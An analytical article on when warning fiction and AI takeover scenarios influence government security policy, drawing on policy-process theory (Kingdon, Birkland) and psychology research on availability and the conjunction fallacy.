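# Conditions under which fictional scenarios move security policy

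## What it means for a story to move security policy

Warning fiction is a novel, film or invented scenario that depicts a future danger and that people take as a warning. Its subjects have included foreign invasion, nuclear war, pandemics, asteroids, computer intrusion and, in recent years, artificial intelligence (AI). Some authors hope that governments will act on their warnings, and governments occasionally seem to have done so, but far more often nothing in government changes. One proposed explanation is that a story changes security policy when it reaches a receptive official with power over the matter, arrives at the right time, shows step by step how the harm would happen, and points to a remedy the official can order. The explanation has some practical interest now because researchers and novelists are publishing AI takeover scenarios (accounts of how AI systems might take power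 against human wishes), and some of them want officials to respond.

It is hard to test whether a story changed a policy. In June 1983 Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager hacks into a military computer, and asked his top general whether that could really happen. Fifteen months later he signed a directive on computer security. MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity* traces the directive to the film. This sequence shows that Reagan noticed the film, but not that the directive depended on it. Willis Ware, a computer scientist who advised the screenwriters, had been warning the Defense Department about the same weakness for years. The directive itself, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), gives the rapid spread of microelectronics as the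 reason for acting. That settles little, since officials would not cite a film in a presidential directive even if it had prompted them to act.

### The kinds of story

Novels and films are the familiar kinds of fictional scenario. Their makers do not usually present the events as a forecast, and officials tend to come across them as any member of the public would, on a weekend or a flight.

A forecast-style scenario, such as the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, is a dated, step-by-step story of the future that its authors present as a prediction or a plausible path. It has a plot, but its authors expect readers to argue with the dates and causal steps. In a tabletop exercise, participants play officials in an invented crisis and decide what to do at each stage as the organisers introduce new developments. The participants may be serving officials, in which case the audience has authority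 from the start.

An AI takeover scenario can take any of these forms. Each presents a hypothetical future as a series of particular events, unlike a briefing paper or a statistical risk estimate.

### A ladder of policy uptake

"The film influenced policy" can mean that a minister mentioned it at dinner or that it led an agency to spend money for ten years. The term "policy uptake" covers any traceable effect of a story on government, and it helps to divide these effects into levels.

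1. An official notices the story and takes it seriously enough to bring it up.
2. The official asks someone with expertise whether the danger is real.
3. A body with authority puts the matter on its agenda, through a review, a working group or a hearing.
4. An official or a legislature decides on a measure, such as a directive, a law or a budget line.
5. Agencies carry the measure out.

Scholars who study how governments use research have worked with a similar device for decades. Landry, Amara and Lamari (2001), in *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization*, surveyed 1,129 Canadian social scientists about whether their results had passed through six cumulative stages: being sent to practitioners, being read, being cited, prompting efforts to use them, influencing a decision, and being applied. They compared each stage with the one below it and found that the main barrier was at the first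 stage, sending results at all. If stories behave like research, most fail before any official reads them, and their failure is little evidence about the quality of their plots. The survey relied on researchers' reports of their own influence, and evidence about stories often has the same weakness because it comes from the novelists and screenwriters themselves.

Distinguishing between the rungs guards against the common mistake of treating evidence of attention as evidence of a decision. Sarantakes, in *The Future-War Literature of the Reagan Era*, concluded that a few of the period's many writers of World War III fiction influenced national security matters. They did so by drawing attention to topics, forcing discussions and giving ideas to people in power, which are real effects but belong on the lower rungs.

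A policy decision may also not last. Reagan's 1984 directive gave the National Security Agency (NSA), a military intelligence agency, control over government computer systems. Officials began to act on the directive, and its steering group approved a *Policy for Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information*. The Electronic Privacy Information Center recounts in *Computer Security Act of 1987* that Congress then cut the agency's role back to technical assistance on the civilian side. Someone counting decisions would record a success here, even though a good part of these arrangements had gone five years later.

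Height on the ladder also doesn't measure direction, since a government may act promptly and thoroughly on a story but do something its author never wanted. Misdirected uptake is policy uptake in which the measures adopted address something other than the story's warning, or work against it. *WarGames* may be a mild example. One of its writers recalled its message as a plea to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but the measures people credit to it concern computer security and hacking. Each case therefore needs separate assessments of how far the effect went and whether it went in the direction the author intended.

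### Causing, speeding up and decorating a decision

Even if an official read a novel and a measure that fits its warning followed, the novel may have played any of several roles. Which one it played depends on what would have happened if the official had never read it.

A novel caused a decision if, without it, the measure would not have been adopted or would have been very different. If the measure would have come anyway, but later or with less backing, the novel sped it up or increased its support. Timing matters in security policy because a defence that arrives three years late may be useless. If the measure would have come at the same time and with the same backing, the novel only gave officials a vivid way to describe a choice they had already made.

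Decoration is probably common. *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (National Research Council, 2012) endorses the view that officials who use scientific findings more often do so to justify an opinion they already hold than because the findings have changed their minds. It also notes that evidence-based programmes made up less than 0.2 per cent of US non-military discretionary spending in 2011. Research deserves an official's attention far more than a thriller does, so a claim that a story directly caused a decision needs strong support.

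Officials' own accounts cannot settle whether a story influenced them, because they may overstate or understate its effect. The National Research Council committee thought it unlikely that people can draw sharp distinctions when they explain how they used a piece of knowledge. In *Popular Culture Matters* (Sabaratnam, Hudson and colleagues, 2019), a symposium on fiction and foreign policy, the political scientist Valerie Hudson judged public admissions of influence to be inadequate evidence because each person knows so many stories. David Sylvan added that officials who quote a novelist may have picked up the books because they already agreed with them. Denials are no more reliable. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who watched films with Reagan at Camp David, told MEL Magazine that it is "just not true" that films shaped the president's views on nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union. He may well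 be right, but a former aide has strong reasons to say so. J. Furman Daniel and Paul Musgrave, whose work the symposium was discussing, compared popular culture to dark matter, an influence that conventional instruments miss partly because people are embarrassed to admit it.

Documents are better evidence of whether a story moved policy. If a draft of the measure predates the official's encounter with the story, the story did not cause the measure, though it may have sped it up. A detail that appears in the story and the measure, but in no earlier expert proposal, suggests that the story had an influence. A factual mistake copied from the story is stronger evidence, because it is hard to explain by coincidence. But even a copied mistake proves only that somebody drew on the story, and the measure might have been adopted without it. Where several governments faced the same danger and only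 one had an official who was taken with the story, the other governments' decisions give a rough idea of what would have happened without it.

All of these checks will miss one kind of influence. Carol Weiss, a founder of the study of research use, argued that social science mostly influences policy through slow diffusion, as ideas filter into officials' thinking over years and change how they define a problem. Fiction may well work the same way. If so, requiring traceable effects will undercount the influence of stories, but that is better than crediting them with anything that resembles them.

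### The four conditions

The proposed explanation, stated more exactly, has four conditions.

- There is an elite reader: a person with authority over the policy, or with direct access to someone who has it, takes the story seriously.
- The timing is right, meaning that the story arrives while officials are able to change the policy, in what the political scientist John Kingdon called a policy window.
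- The story has a concrete mechanism, a chain of specific steps from the present to the harm that an expert can check.
- There is an actionable remedy, a measure that an existing official or body could order, fund or enact now.

The last of these has some independent backing from people who study films. David Kirby, who interviewed scientists working as advisers in Hollywood, told MEL Magazine that such films present a frightening future as one that viewers have the power to prevent. He compared them to the Ghost of Christmas Future.

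The main weakness of these conditions is that they come from comparing well-known successes. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, the political scientist Geddes re-examined three highly regarded studies in comparative politics that had looked only at cases where the outcome occurred. When she tested their arguments on cases chosen without regard to the outcome, the conclusion changed each time. She described choosing cases by their outcome as one of her discipline's most durable conventions.

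You can't tell whether a concrete mechanism helps a story move policy by studying only the stories that succeeded. Suppose, for example, that 10 of 100 stories moved policy, and that 8 of those 10 had a concrete mechanism, as did 72 of the 90 that failed. Then 8 of the 80 stories with a mechanism succeeded, as did 2 of the 20 without one. The success rate is one in ten in both groups, so the mechanism made no difference.

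The popular case for fiction rests on lists of this kind. Max Harms, a novelist and AI safety researcher, assembled a long one in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Fiction*, running from *WarGames* to the H. G. Wells novel that the physicist Leo Szilard remembered when he began thinking about nuclear chain reactions. Harms concedes that some of the links may be coincidence, including one he draws between an old Reagan film and Reagan's missile defence programme, but argues that many small nudges add up even if no single one is certain. However, errors in a list compiled by looking for influence are more likely to invent an influence than to hide one, so they don't cancel out as the list grows. Repeating the anecdotes doesn't make them better supported either. World Politics Review's *Over the Horizon* reports that *The Riddle of the Sands*, a 1903 novel about a German invasion fleet, "apparently"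 helped persuade Winston Churchill to move the Royal Navy to northern bases, though Churchill didn't take charge of the navy until 1911, eight years after the book came out.

The obvious fix is to include failures, but that requires deciding what to count. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in qualitative research, observes that disputes over such bias often turn out to be disputes over how to define the outcome and which cases to compare. Both problems arise here. A story that led to a hearing but not a law counts as a success on the third rung and a failure on the fourth. The comparison group could be every published warning story, nearly all of which no official saw, or only those that officials can be shown to have noticed. The narrower group is more useful for judging timing, mechanism and remedy, because its stories had roughly the same kind of reader.

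An official taking the story seriously is both a condition for success and the lowest rung of the ladder. If reaching that rung counts as success, the condition is circular, because every success meets it by definition. It is informative only as a claim about the higher rungs. Timing has a related problem, because a policy window is easy to identify after a policy has passed. A fair test would score the conditions without knowing how each case turned out.

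Even when a condition passes such a test, researchers still have to rule out other explanations. The policy may already have been in preparation, or officials may have cited the story afterwards only as an illustration. The story and the policy may also have had a common source. Screenwriters and novelists consult experts who also advise governments, so a film and a directive can resemble each other because both drew on the same expert's concerns.

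### What the different kinds of evidence can establish

Theories of the policy process describe when governments are open to new ideas. Scholars developed them without drawing on a list of famous novels, so they provide a partly independent check on the four conditions, especially timing. The check is loose, however. The National Research Council committee reviewed many competing models and found that together they fall far short of a predictive theory of policy making.

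Experiments address the problem Sylvan raised, because when a researcher randomly assigns people to read a story or not, prior agreement cannot explain the difference between the groups. They can show that a story changes judgements of risk or political attitudes, but not whether a change measured by questionnaire lasts through a month of briefings, budget fights and disagreement from colleagues. Experiments on participants without policy authority also cannot show whether a story would lead an official to sign a directive.

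Researchers who interview and observe policy professionals get closer to the setting where policy is made. Carpenter noted in *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016) that scholars often assert a link between popular culture and global policy but rarely examine it with observational data. She interviewed leading advocates in the campaign to ban fully autonomous weapons and attended its main events. Such work can show how people use fiction in their jobs, including uses they would not have thought to mention, but it cannot show what they would have done without the fiction.

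Only historical cases allow anyone to trace a story through every stage, from dated drafts to the fate of the measure. There are few such cases, and the famous ones are overrepresented. In the *Popular Culture Matters* symposium, Kathleen Brennan raised this objection to Daniel and Musgrave's study of Tom Clancy, a bestselling techno-thriller writer already known to be popular among the conservatives then in power. They replied that they had deliberately chosen a hard case, since sceptics least expect fiction to have any effect at the highest levels of government, on questions of state survival. A hard case can establish that an effect is possible, but Brennan had questioned how much we can learn about other authors from one conspicuous example.

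Unlike with the older cases, researchers studying AI policy in 2025 and 2026 can list the scenarios before knowing which will be remembered, and the failures are still easy to find. However, the internal papers are mostly closed, and many of the measures are too new to show whether agencies will carry them out. Officials were also learning of real AI incidents in the same months as the scenarios, so an official who became worried may have been responding to either.

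## What theories of the policy process predict about stories

Governments know of far more problems than they have time to deal with. The multiple streams framework, which John Kingdon published in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), is one of the most widely used accounts of how a few of those problems lead to new policy. Kingdon built it largely from 240 interviews, and he studied health and transport policy in the US federal government rather than fiction. But a novel that worries an official only adds one more problem, and the framework describes what else has to be in place before that worry can lead to new policy.

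Kingdon's account of policymaking borrows from the "garbage can" model of organisations, in which problems, solutions and people with decisions to make develop separately and sometimes come together. He rejected the textbook sequence in which officials identify a problem, civil servants prepare options, and officials choose the best one. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain in *Multiple streams analysis* that attention often moves to another problem before anyone can design a solution from scratch, so somebody needs to have prepared one beforehand.

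### Three streams and a window

Kingdon's problem stream contains the conditions competing for officials' attention. Officials learn about these conditions from indicators (statistics such as disease cases or crime rates), from feedback on existing programmes, and from focusing events such as a plane crash. Somebody has to persuade officials that a change in the figures, or a crash, is a problem for government to address. Even a major event may not hold their attention unless it reinforces a worry they already had. Cairney and Zahariadis add that attention may last only when officials know a solution exists.

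The policy stream contains the solutions. Researchers, congressional staff, budget officials and interest groups circulate proposals for years, criticising and revising them in what Kingdon called a "policy primeval soup". The proposals that survive tend to meet five criteria:

- they would work if an agency carried them out;
- they fit the values of the specialists in the field;
- their expected cost is tolerable;
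- the public, or the part of it that matters, would accept them;
- elected officials have a reasonable chance of being receptive.

Cutting every military computer off from the telephone network would have stopped the teenage hacker in *WarGames*, but a proposal to do so after the film's release would probably have been rejected as too expensive and impractical. Giving an existing agency responsibility for computer security was much easier to accept.

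The politics stream covers elections, turnover in office, pressure from interest groups and the national mood (officials' sense of what the public will support). Officials seldom abandon established beliefs because of a good argument, so a proposal may have to wait until others replace them.

Policy changes markedly only when the three streams join, during what Kingdon called a policy window. A policy entrepreneur joins them, having invested time and reputation in a favoured solution and looked for a problem to attach it to. Cairney (2018), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, compares a window to a space launch, which controllers abort unless every relevant factor is right. He says successful entrepreneurs tell a persuasive story about the problem, have a feasible solution ready, and adapt to the kind of window they face. Entrepreneurs can do more in smaller systems. One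 in a Canadian municipality influenced all three streams and secured $100,000 for emergency management, whereas Kingdon compared entrepreneurs in Washington to surfers waiting for a big wave.

Policy windows are more predictable than the metaphor suggests. In a quantitative study of Canadian politics that Cairney discusses, Michael Howlett found that windows following routine events such as elections were far more common than random ones. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé 2026) describes a later model by Nicole Herweg and colleagues, in which an agenda window joins a problem to a proposal and a separate decision window determines whether the proposal has the political support to pass. These correspond roughly to the third and fourth rungs of the ladder of policy uptake. A story may help in the agenda window but be useless in the decision window, when legislators are bargaining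 over votes.

### Whether a film or novel can be a focusing event

Kingdon's concept of a focusing event was loose enough to include a film. He counted disasters such as plane crashes, powerful symbols that catch on, and policymakers' personal experiences. *WarGames* might have qualified as a symbol, and Reagan's watching it as a personal experience.

The political scientist Thomas Birkland narrowed the idea so that researchers could measure it. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland 2019) argues for dropping symbols and personal experiences because they are different phenomena from an event with a definite time and place. His 1997 definition of a potential focusing event, quoted in full in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues 2021), has five parts, and a film or novel fits most of them poorly.

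- The event is sudden. A film has a release date, but nothing harmful happens on that date, and an official may see the film months later.
- It is relatively rare. Warning stories are common. A story that the whole government is discussing is rare, but nobody can identify it in advance.
- It is harmful or reveals "the possibility of future harms". A story comes closest here, since it can describe a possible harm. But a real break-in proves that a break-in can happen, whereas a film leaves the question open. Reagan had to ask his general.
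- The actual or potential harm falls on a particular area or community of interest. A novel about the destruction of one city could satisfy this on paper, though it leaves no survivors to testify or lobby. An AI takeover scenario in which everyone is a victim doesn't satisfy it.
- Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time. Audiences find a novel over months or years, and the public may never hear about a tabletop exercise.

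DeLeo and colleagues checked COVID-19 against the definition in a similar way, and it also failed. Experts had expected a pandemic, the virus wasn't confined to one area or community, and US policymakers apparently knew about it weeks or months before the general public. It still took over the congressional agenda. An event can therefore fail the definition and still have a large effect, but COVID-19 had killed more than two million people by the time they wrote, and a story has nothing comparable to make up for failing the definition.

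A story can also give people a name for a worry they already have. Kingdon's example of a symbol was the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of medical technology. He thought such symbols reinforced something already happening and seldom started it. If stories work like symbols, they will have the most effect on officials who are already half convinced, usually by speeding up a decision.

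A story can also supply a vivid image of a danger, which makes the danger easier to bring to mind. Birkland credits pictures of oiled animals in the Alaskan wilderness with much of the attention that the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill received. A novelist or film-maker can create an image before any disaster has happened.

Stories may matter most as preparation for a later event. Kingdon held that focusing events need an "accompaniment", meaning ideas that are already in circulation. Congress passed the Patriot Act within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the political right had wanted many if not most of its provisions for years. Most of the aviation security measures debated after the attacks were also old ideas. An official who has read a scenario may understand a later accident in the scenario's terms, as some officials may have done with the AI incidents of 2026. Researchers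 would then probably attribute any resulting policy change to the accident rather than the scenario.

Many people believe that the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 caused the collapse of the American nuclear power industry, but they may be wrong. Birkland cites research by Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones showing that the civilian nuclear option was practically dead by 1974. People can make the same mistake with a film, crediting it with a change that was already under way.

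### Acting before a disaster

Most warning fiction concerns things that have not happened, so its writers are asking for what the political scientist Rob DeLeo calls anticipatory policymaking. Governments sometimes do this. *Information Matters…Sometimes* (DeLeo 2017) compared American responses to several diseases. From 2004 to 2007, when Southeast Asia had small outbreaks of bird flu that never became a pandemic, Congress passed one law organising the federal response to health emergencies and another protecting vaccine manufacturers from lawsuits. The 2009 swine flu pandemic and the 2014 Ebola epidemic were far larger and reached the agenda at once, but produced few new national laws or programmes while they lasted.

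DeLeo argues that the slow rise in bird flu cases left time for entrepreneurs to appear, solutions to develop and coalitions to form. A slow build-up does not guarantee attention, since Congress largely ignored the small Ebola outbreaks of the 1990s. But when gradual evidence did catch officials' attention, substantive change was more likely than after a sudden surge.

This is encouraging for writers of warning fiction, because it means that governments can act without a catastrophe. But officials who supported the bird flu laws had a count of human cases that few people disputed, which a novel lacks. DeLeo cautions that public health is unusual in this respect and that measures of the economy or the climate are disputed much more. A story probably has a better chance of influencing policy when an accepted measure of the danger is rising at the same time.

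An official who prepares early also takes a political risk. *Getting Ready for Disaster*, Murphy's article about DeLeo's book on the subject, reports DeLeo's point that nobody could test how well the bird flu planning worked, because the pandemic never came. The costs of preparation are visible at once, but an official who acts on a novel and succeeds completely may have no visible result to justify them.

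### Policy stories and their morals

The multiple streams framework does little to explain how one story differs from another. The newer Narrative Policy Framework addresses this directly. Warnement (2015) explains in *Defining, Explaining and Testing the Role of Focusing Events in Policy Change* that researchers using the framework break a policy story into a setting, a plot, characters and a preferred policy outcome, which serves as the moral. At a minimum, the story must take a position on policy and include one hero, villain or victim. Researchers code these elements in news coverage or interest groups' statements and test whether differences in them help explain what governments do.

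Much warning fiction is incomplete by this standard, because it has heroes and victims but no position on any policy that an agency could carry out. Someone else has to supply the moral, and may choose a different one from the author's. The political scientist Deborah Stone, whom Warnement quotes, described conflicts over the causes of a problem as fights about "the possibility of control and the assignment of responsibility". An adviser who tells a minister what a film is really about is taking part in such a fight.

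The institution that responds also affects which moral becomes policy. Birkland and Regina Lawrence found that after the 1999 Columbine school shooting, journalists and members of Congress blamed guns, video games, lax parenting, uninvolved communities and underfunded prevention programmes. The laws that followed dealt mainly with harsher penalties and money for school security and violence prevention, because Congress could easily legislate on those. This suggests that officials can take a warning seriously and still misdirect their response, because they use the powers they have whether or not those powers fit the warning.

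### Where the four conditions come from, and what they omit

The politics stream supports the case for an elite reader because a proposal needs receptive decision makers. In most fields, one convinced reader would not be enough. Cairney and Zahariadis note that American presidents are good at raising issues but may struggle to produce solutions or get major changes through Congress, except perhaps in foreign policy. Parts of security policy are probably an exception too, since Reagan could sign his computer security directive without a vote.

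Winning over the public is a less certain way to influence policy. Signé reports a study by Daniel Schiff which found that public attention to AI on social media led congressional attention only when people were discussing AI's economic side. Discussion of its ethical implications had no such influence. AI takeover scenarios aren't clearly economic or ethical, so even widely read ones may not get Congress's attention.

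Timing corresponds to the policy window. If a window is defined as the moment when a problem, a solution and favourable politics come together, then saying "the timing was right" already implies that there was a remedy and a receptive official. To be a separate condition, timing has to refer to dates that anyone could know without seeing the result, such as the date of an election, a new administration or a recent accident.

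Theories of the policy process give the concrete mechanism the least support. Kingdon's feasibility test applies to the solution and doesn't require a detailed account of the danger. Cairney describes successful policy entrepreneurs as telling simple stories that mix facts with emotion, and Birkland argues that some ambiguity helps policy change because it leaves room for compromise. The better argument for a mechanism is that a worried official asks an expert, who needs specific steps to check. Those steps also show where a measure could interrupt the harm. On this reasoning, a mechanism should do little to win attention but should help turn attention into a decision.

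An actionable remedy has the strongest support, because an open policy window cannot lead to a new policy if there is no measure to adopt. The remedy need not be in the story, as long as a workable measure is available to the official. Officials do sometimes adopt vague remedies. Cairney describes British governments enthusiastically embracing "prevention" in public services with little idea of how to deliver it. A story that inspires such a commitment may reach the fourth rung of the ladder but not the fifth.

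The largest omission from the four conditions is the policy entrepreneur, the person who carries an issue forward. After Reagan asked about *WarGames*, other people had to draft the directive and get agencies to agree to it before he signed it. Novelists rarely do such work. Most are closer to what Signé, borrowing a term from Åsa Knaggård, calls a "problem broker", a person who gets others to see something as a public problem without proposing a solution. Because the conditions include the reader but not the entrepreneur, anyone who applies them will credit the story with the entrepreneur's work.

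The four conditions also omit most of the politics stream. A scenario could meet all four and still fail if a receptive official faces a hostile legislature, a rival agency or an organised industry. The opposition may be especially capable in AI policy. Signé cites research describing large technology companies as "super policy entrepreneurs" that promote some AI problems over others, offer their own platforms as solutions and fund lobbying.

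### A theory that is hard to prove wrong

Researchers can easily use the multiple streams framework to explain any outcome after the fact, by saying that the streams joined if a measure passed or that one was missing if it failed. They can produce a publishable case study after reading one book, or a couple of its chapters. In *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, Cairney and Jones (2016) examined 41 studies, drawn mainly from a list that a leading scholar of the framework had compiled to illustrate the research, and found that only three clearly stated and tested hypotheses. As a check, they use a larger review of 311 applications, of which 39 had clearly stated hypotheses.

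Some of the more careful studies have produced results that fit the theories poorly. A survey about violence prevention in Texas schools found the same people defining the problems and devising the solutions, although Kingdon had treated these as separate streams. A novelist who consults such people may therefore be repeating a proposal that is already in circulation. In a Chinese case, a proposal attracted high-level attention because the bureaucracy could not deal with it routinely, which nearly contradicts the feasibility criterion. Birkland calls his own theory of focusing events "entirely retrodictive" because nobody knows how much an event will matter until its effects have appeared.

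The framework's defenders accept much of this. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis reply that an international network of scholars has since agreed on shared hypotheses and begun testing them systematically in different countries and political systems. They counted 334 applications of the framework published between 2014 and 2022. Cairney and Zahariadis had already proposed measurable indicators, summarised by Signé, such as a window's size and duration and an entrepreneur's persistence, access to power and skill at building coalitions.

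This is a fair answer to the criticism that the framework can't be tested, but it doesn't show that the framework passes the tests. The evidence on security policy is also thin. Health, governance and the environment account for 65 per cent of the newer applications, and neither defence nor foreign relations is among the six largest fields. The framework is therefore more useful for making predictions about fiction than for proving that the four conditions are right.

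### Predictions that could fail

The predictions below apply to stories that an identifiable official is known to have noticed. They cover the following two years, the period in which Birkland looks for the effects of an event. The numerical thresholds are judgements, but they have to be fixed in advance. There are probably too few documented cases for a statistical test, though even a handful could count against the first prediction.

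1. When a measure follows a story, a written proposal for much the same measure will usually predate the official's encounter with it. If more than half of the measures have no such predecessor, stories are a source of new solutions and the theory is wrong about them.
2. Among stories with equally powerful readers, those that an advocate used to promote a specific measure will lead to a decision at least twice as often as the rest. Similar rates would mean that the entrepreneur matters less than Kingdon thought.
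3. Decisions will be more frequent when the official meets the story within a year after a change of administration or a real incident of the kind depicted. If they are just as frequent at other times, timing should come off the list.
4. Measures that one official can order will make up a larger share of the policies that follow stories than of security policies in general. If laws are just as prominent, a single elite reader is less important than the four conditions imply.
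5. A concrete mechanism will make little difference to whether an official mentions a story, but it will raise the chance that attention leads to a decision. If stories with and without one lead to decisions equally often, the mechanism is unnecessary.
6. When a story names no remedy, the measure that follows will more often depart from the author's warning. If stories with explicit remedies are misdirected just as often, then writing the remedy into the plot gives an author no protection.

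## How vivid scenarios change judgements of probability

Reagan's first response to *WarGames* was to ask whether the events in it could really happen. Officials have to answer a similar question before they spend money on a danger that has never materialised. A novel or film gives them no new evidence, because its author made the events up. But psychologists have found since the 1970s that people often think an event more likely simply because they have pictured it. Under some conditions, picturing an event makes it seem less likely.

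### The availability heuristic

The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In *Availability* (1973), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 of the 152 chose first place for most of the letters. Words that begin with K are easier to think of than words with K in third place, and people seem to have mistaken that ease for frequency.

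The heuristic often works well because people tend to recall common things more easily. It misleads them when something is easy to recall for another reason, such as being dramatic.

People cannot estimate the probability of an event that has never happened by counting past instances. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that they instead try to construct a story leading from the present to the event. If a convincing story comes to mind, they judge the event likely, and if none does, they treat it as close to impossible. A novelist or film-maker supplies the story for them. Tversky and Kahneman expected many readers to have noticed that an accidental nuclear war seemed more likely after a film that vividly showed one. They were appealing to experience, not reporting an experiment, but their remark fits *WarGames*, released ten years later, well.

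They also thought that one compelling scenario makes others harder to think of. An official who has just watched a film in which a teenager breaks into a computer by telephone may give less thought to an employee who sells the passwords. If so, a story could alert officials to a real danger and still misdirect policy.

### Imagining an event, and failing to imagine it

Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested the idea on the 1976 American presidential election. Before the vote, undergraduates imagined either that Jimmy Carter had won or that Gerald Ford had, and each group became more inclined to predict the victory it had imagined. Earlier researchers had found a similar effect when they asked people to explain a hypothetical outcome, and had attributed it to the causal connections people made while explaining. Carroll argued that making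 the outcome easier to imagine is enough to produce the effect.

In a 1982 study by Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter, people who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. In the same research, homeowners who had imagined themselves enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe.

All of these events were easy to picture. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012, a reprint of their 1985 paper) also tested one that was hard to picture. Students were told about a disease that was supposedly spreading on campus. Some read about familiar symptoms, such as muscle aches and severe headaches, and others about symptoms that are hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Within each group, some students only read the description,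 while the rest also imagined catching the disease. Compared with only reading, imagining the disease made students think they were more likely to catch it when the symptoms were familiar, but less likely when the symptoms were hard to picture.

People apparently treat the difficulty of bringing something to mind as information. In a later experiment on memory, people who recalled 12 occasions when they had been assertive rated themselves as less assertive than people who recalled six. The effect disappeared when the researchers gave participants another explanation for the difficulty.

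The disease experiment is relevant to the claim that a story needs a concrete mechanism, because readers who try to imagine a technical mechanism and fail could end up less worried than if they had read a one-line warning. A boy dialling telephone numbers until a computer answers is easy for an expert to check and for a minister to picture. An accurate account of how attackers corrupt a compiler, the tool that turns source code into a working program, might satisfy the expert but leave the minister thinking the danger far-fetched. A film-maker can reduce this risk by showing the mechanism, whereas an official reading a briefing paper has to imagine most of it.

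This finding complicates the prediction from theories of the policy process that a mechanism does little to win attention. A mechanism that is easy to picture may help a scenario win attention, the lowest level of policy uptake, while one that is hard to picture may hinder it. However, students judging their own chance of catching an invented disease are in a very different position from a minister judging a national danger, so the effect may differ in size even if its direction is the same.

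### Why a more detailed story can seem more likely

A story comes true only if all of its steps happen. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A).

The last term cannot be more than 1, so A and B together can never be more likely than A alone. The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of rating the combination as more likely than one of its parts.

Professional forecasters also make the mistake of judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, and they published the results in 1983. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations during 1983. The other group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations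 in the same year. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the two events together. The effect was smaller for a 30 per cent fall in American oil consumption, which forecasters gave a 0.22 per cent chance on its own and a 0.36 per cent chance when the question added a dramatic rise in oil prices.

Much of the effect seems to come from the causal link between events. Tversky and Kahneman asked students about a man picked at random from a health survey. Of 115 students, 58 per cent thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than simply to have had a heart attack. When the question assigned the age and the heart attack to two unrelated men, the error rate fell to 29 per cent. Thriller writers look for motives that explain an act, are fairly likely in themselves and are not obvious. In problems about crimes,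 Tversky and Kahneman found that mentioning such a motive tended to make the act seem more likely.

How plausible a story seems can differ from how probable it is. One example would be a novel in which a foreign intelligence agency blacks out a city.

| Step | Chance, if the earlier steps have happened | Chance of the story so far |
|---|---|---|
| The agency steals an engineer's password | 60% | 60% |
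| The password opens the power company's control system | 70% | 42% |
| Nobody notices the intrusion for a month | 80% | 34% |
| A crisis leads the agency to use its access | 50% | 17% |
| The blackout lasts for more than a day | 50% | 8% |

Every step has at least an even chance of happening, but the whole story has only about an 8 per cent chance. If the novelist adds that the agency is retaliating for the arrest of one of its officers, and there is an even chance that this is the motive, the figure falls to about 4 per cent. Yet most readers would probably find the new version more convincing. The same arithmetic applies to a forecast-style scenario with a long chain of dated steps, such as *AI 2027*.

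The arithmetic covers only one route to a long blackout, so it does not show that a long blackout is unlikely. If all the other routes have a combined chance of 20 per cent, and none of them can occur together with the novelist's, the chance of a long blackout is about 28 per cent. Critics who multiply a scenario's steps and then dismiss the danger make the opposite mistake from readers who believe the plot. Tversky and Kahneman also warned that people who judge by scenarios tend to think an outcome that follows from a sequence of likely steps, such as the success of a plan, is more likely than an equally probable one that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as its failure. Asterisk's *How Not To Predict The Future* describes how experienced forecasters break a complicated question into smaller ones. When a danger has many causes, they have to include those that do not appear in any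 novel.

In Istanbul, the researchers may have given the second group useful information. A forecaster who had not thought of Poland might reasonably give a higher estimate when reminded of it, and no single forecaster gave two contradictory answers. The two groups' averages can't both be right, but the experiment does not establish which is wrong. The invasion story may have pushed one group's estimates too high, or the other group may have guessed too low because they had not thought of a cause. Extra information can't explain every such error, though. In another version of the heart attack question, 147 students estimated both percentages themselves, and 65 per cent gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had one.

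### What scenario exercises do to experts

Consultants who run scenario exercises hope to reduce overconfidence by having clients imagine many futures instead of one. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has spent decades scoring experts' political predictions, tried the technique on some of those experts. They worked through possible futures for the Japanese economy and for Canada, including Canada's breakup. According to Econlib's (2006) account of Tetlock's book, each expert's probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100 per cent before the exercise, as they should when exactly one outcome must occur. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158 per cent. The experts had also raised their probabilities for events that did not happen, so the exercise made them less accurate as well as inconsistent.

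Tetlock calls experts foxes if they are open-minded and draw on many ideas, and hedgehogs if they explain most things with one big theory. Foxes are usually the better forecasters, but in this exercise the foxes who specialised in the country under discussion made the largest errors. Hedgehogs were less affected because they dismissed the strange scenarios. Specialists may be vulnerable because they know enough to fill in each branch of the story, such as which province would leave after Quebec. Most writers of warning fiction probably hope to reach open-minded officials who know the field well, but these officials may also be the readers most likely to overestimate the probability of the events described.

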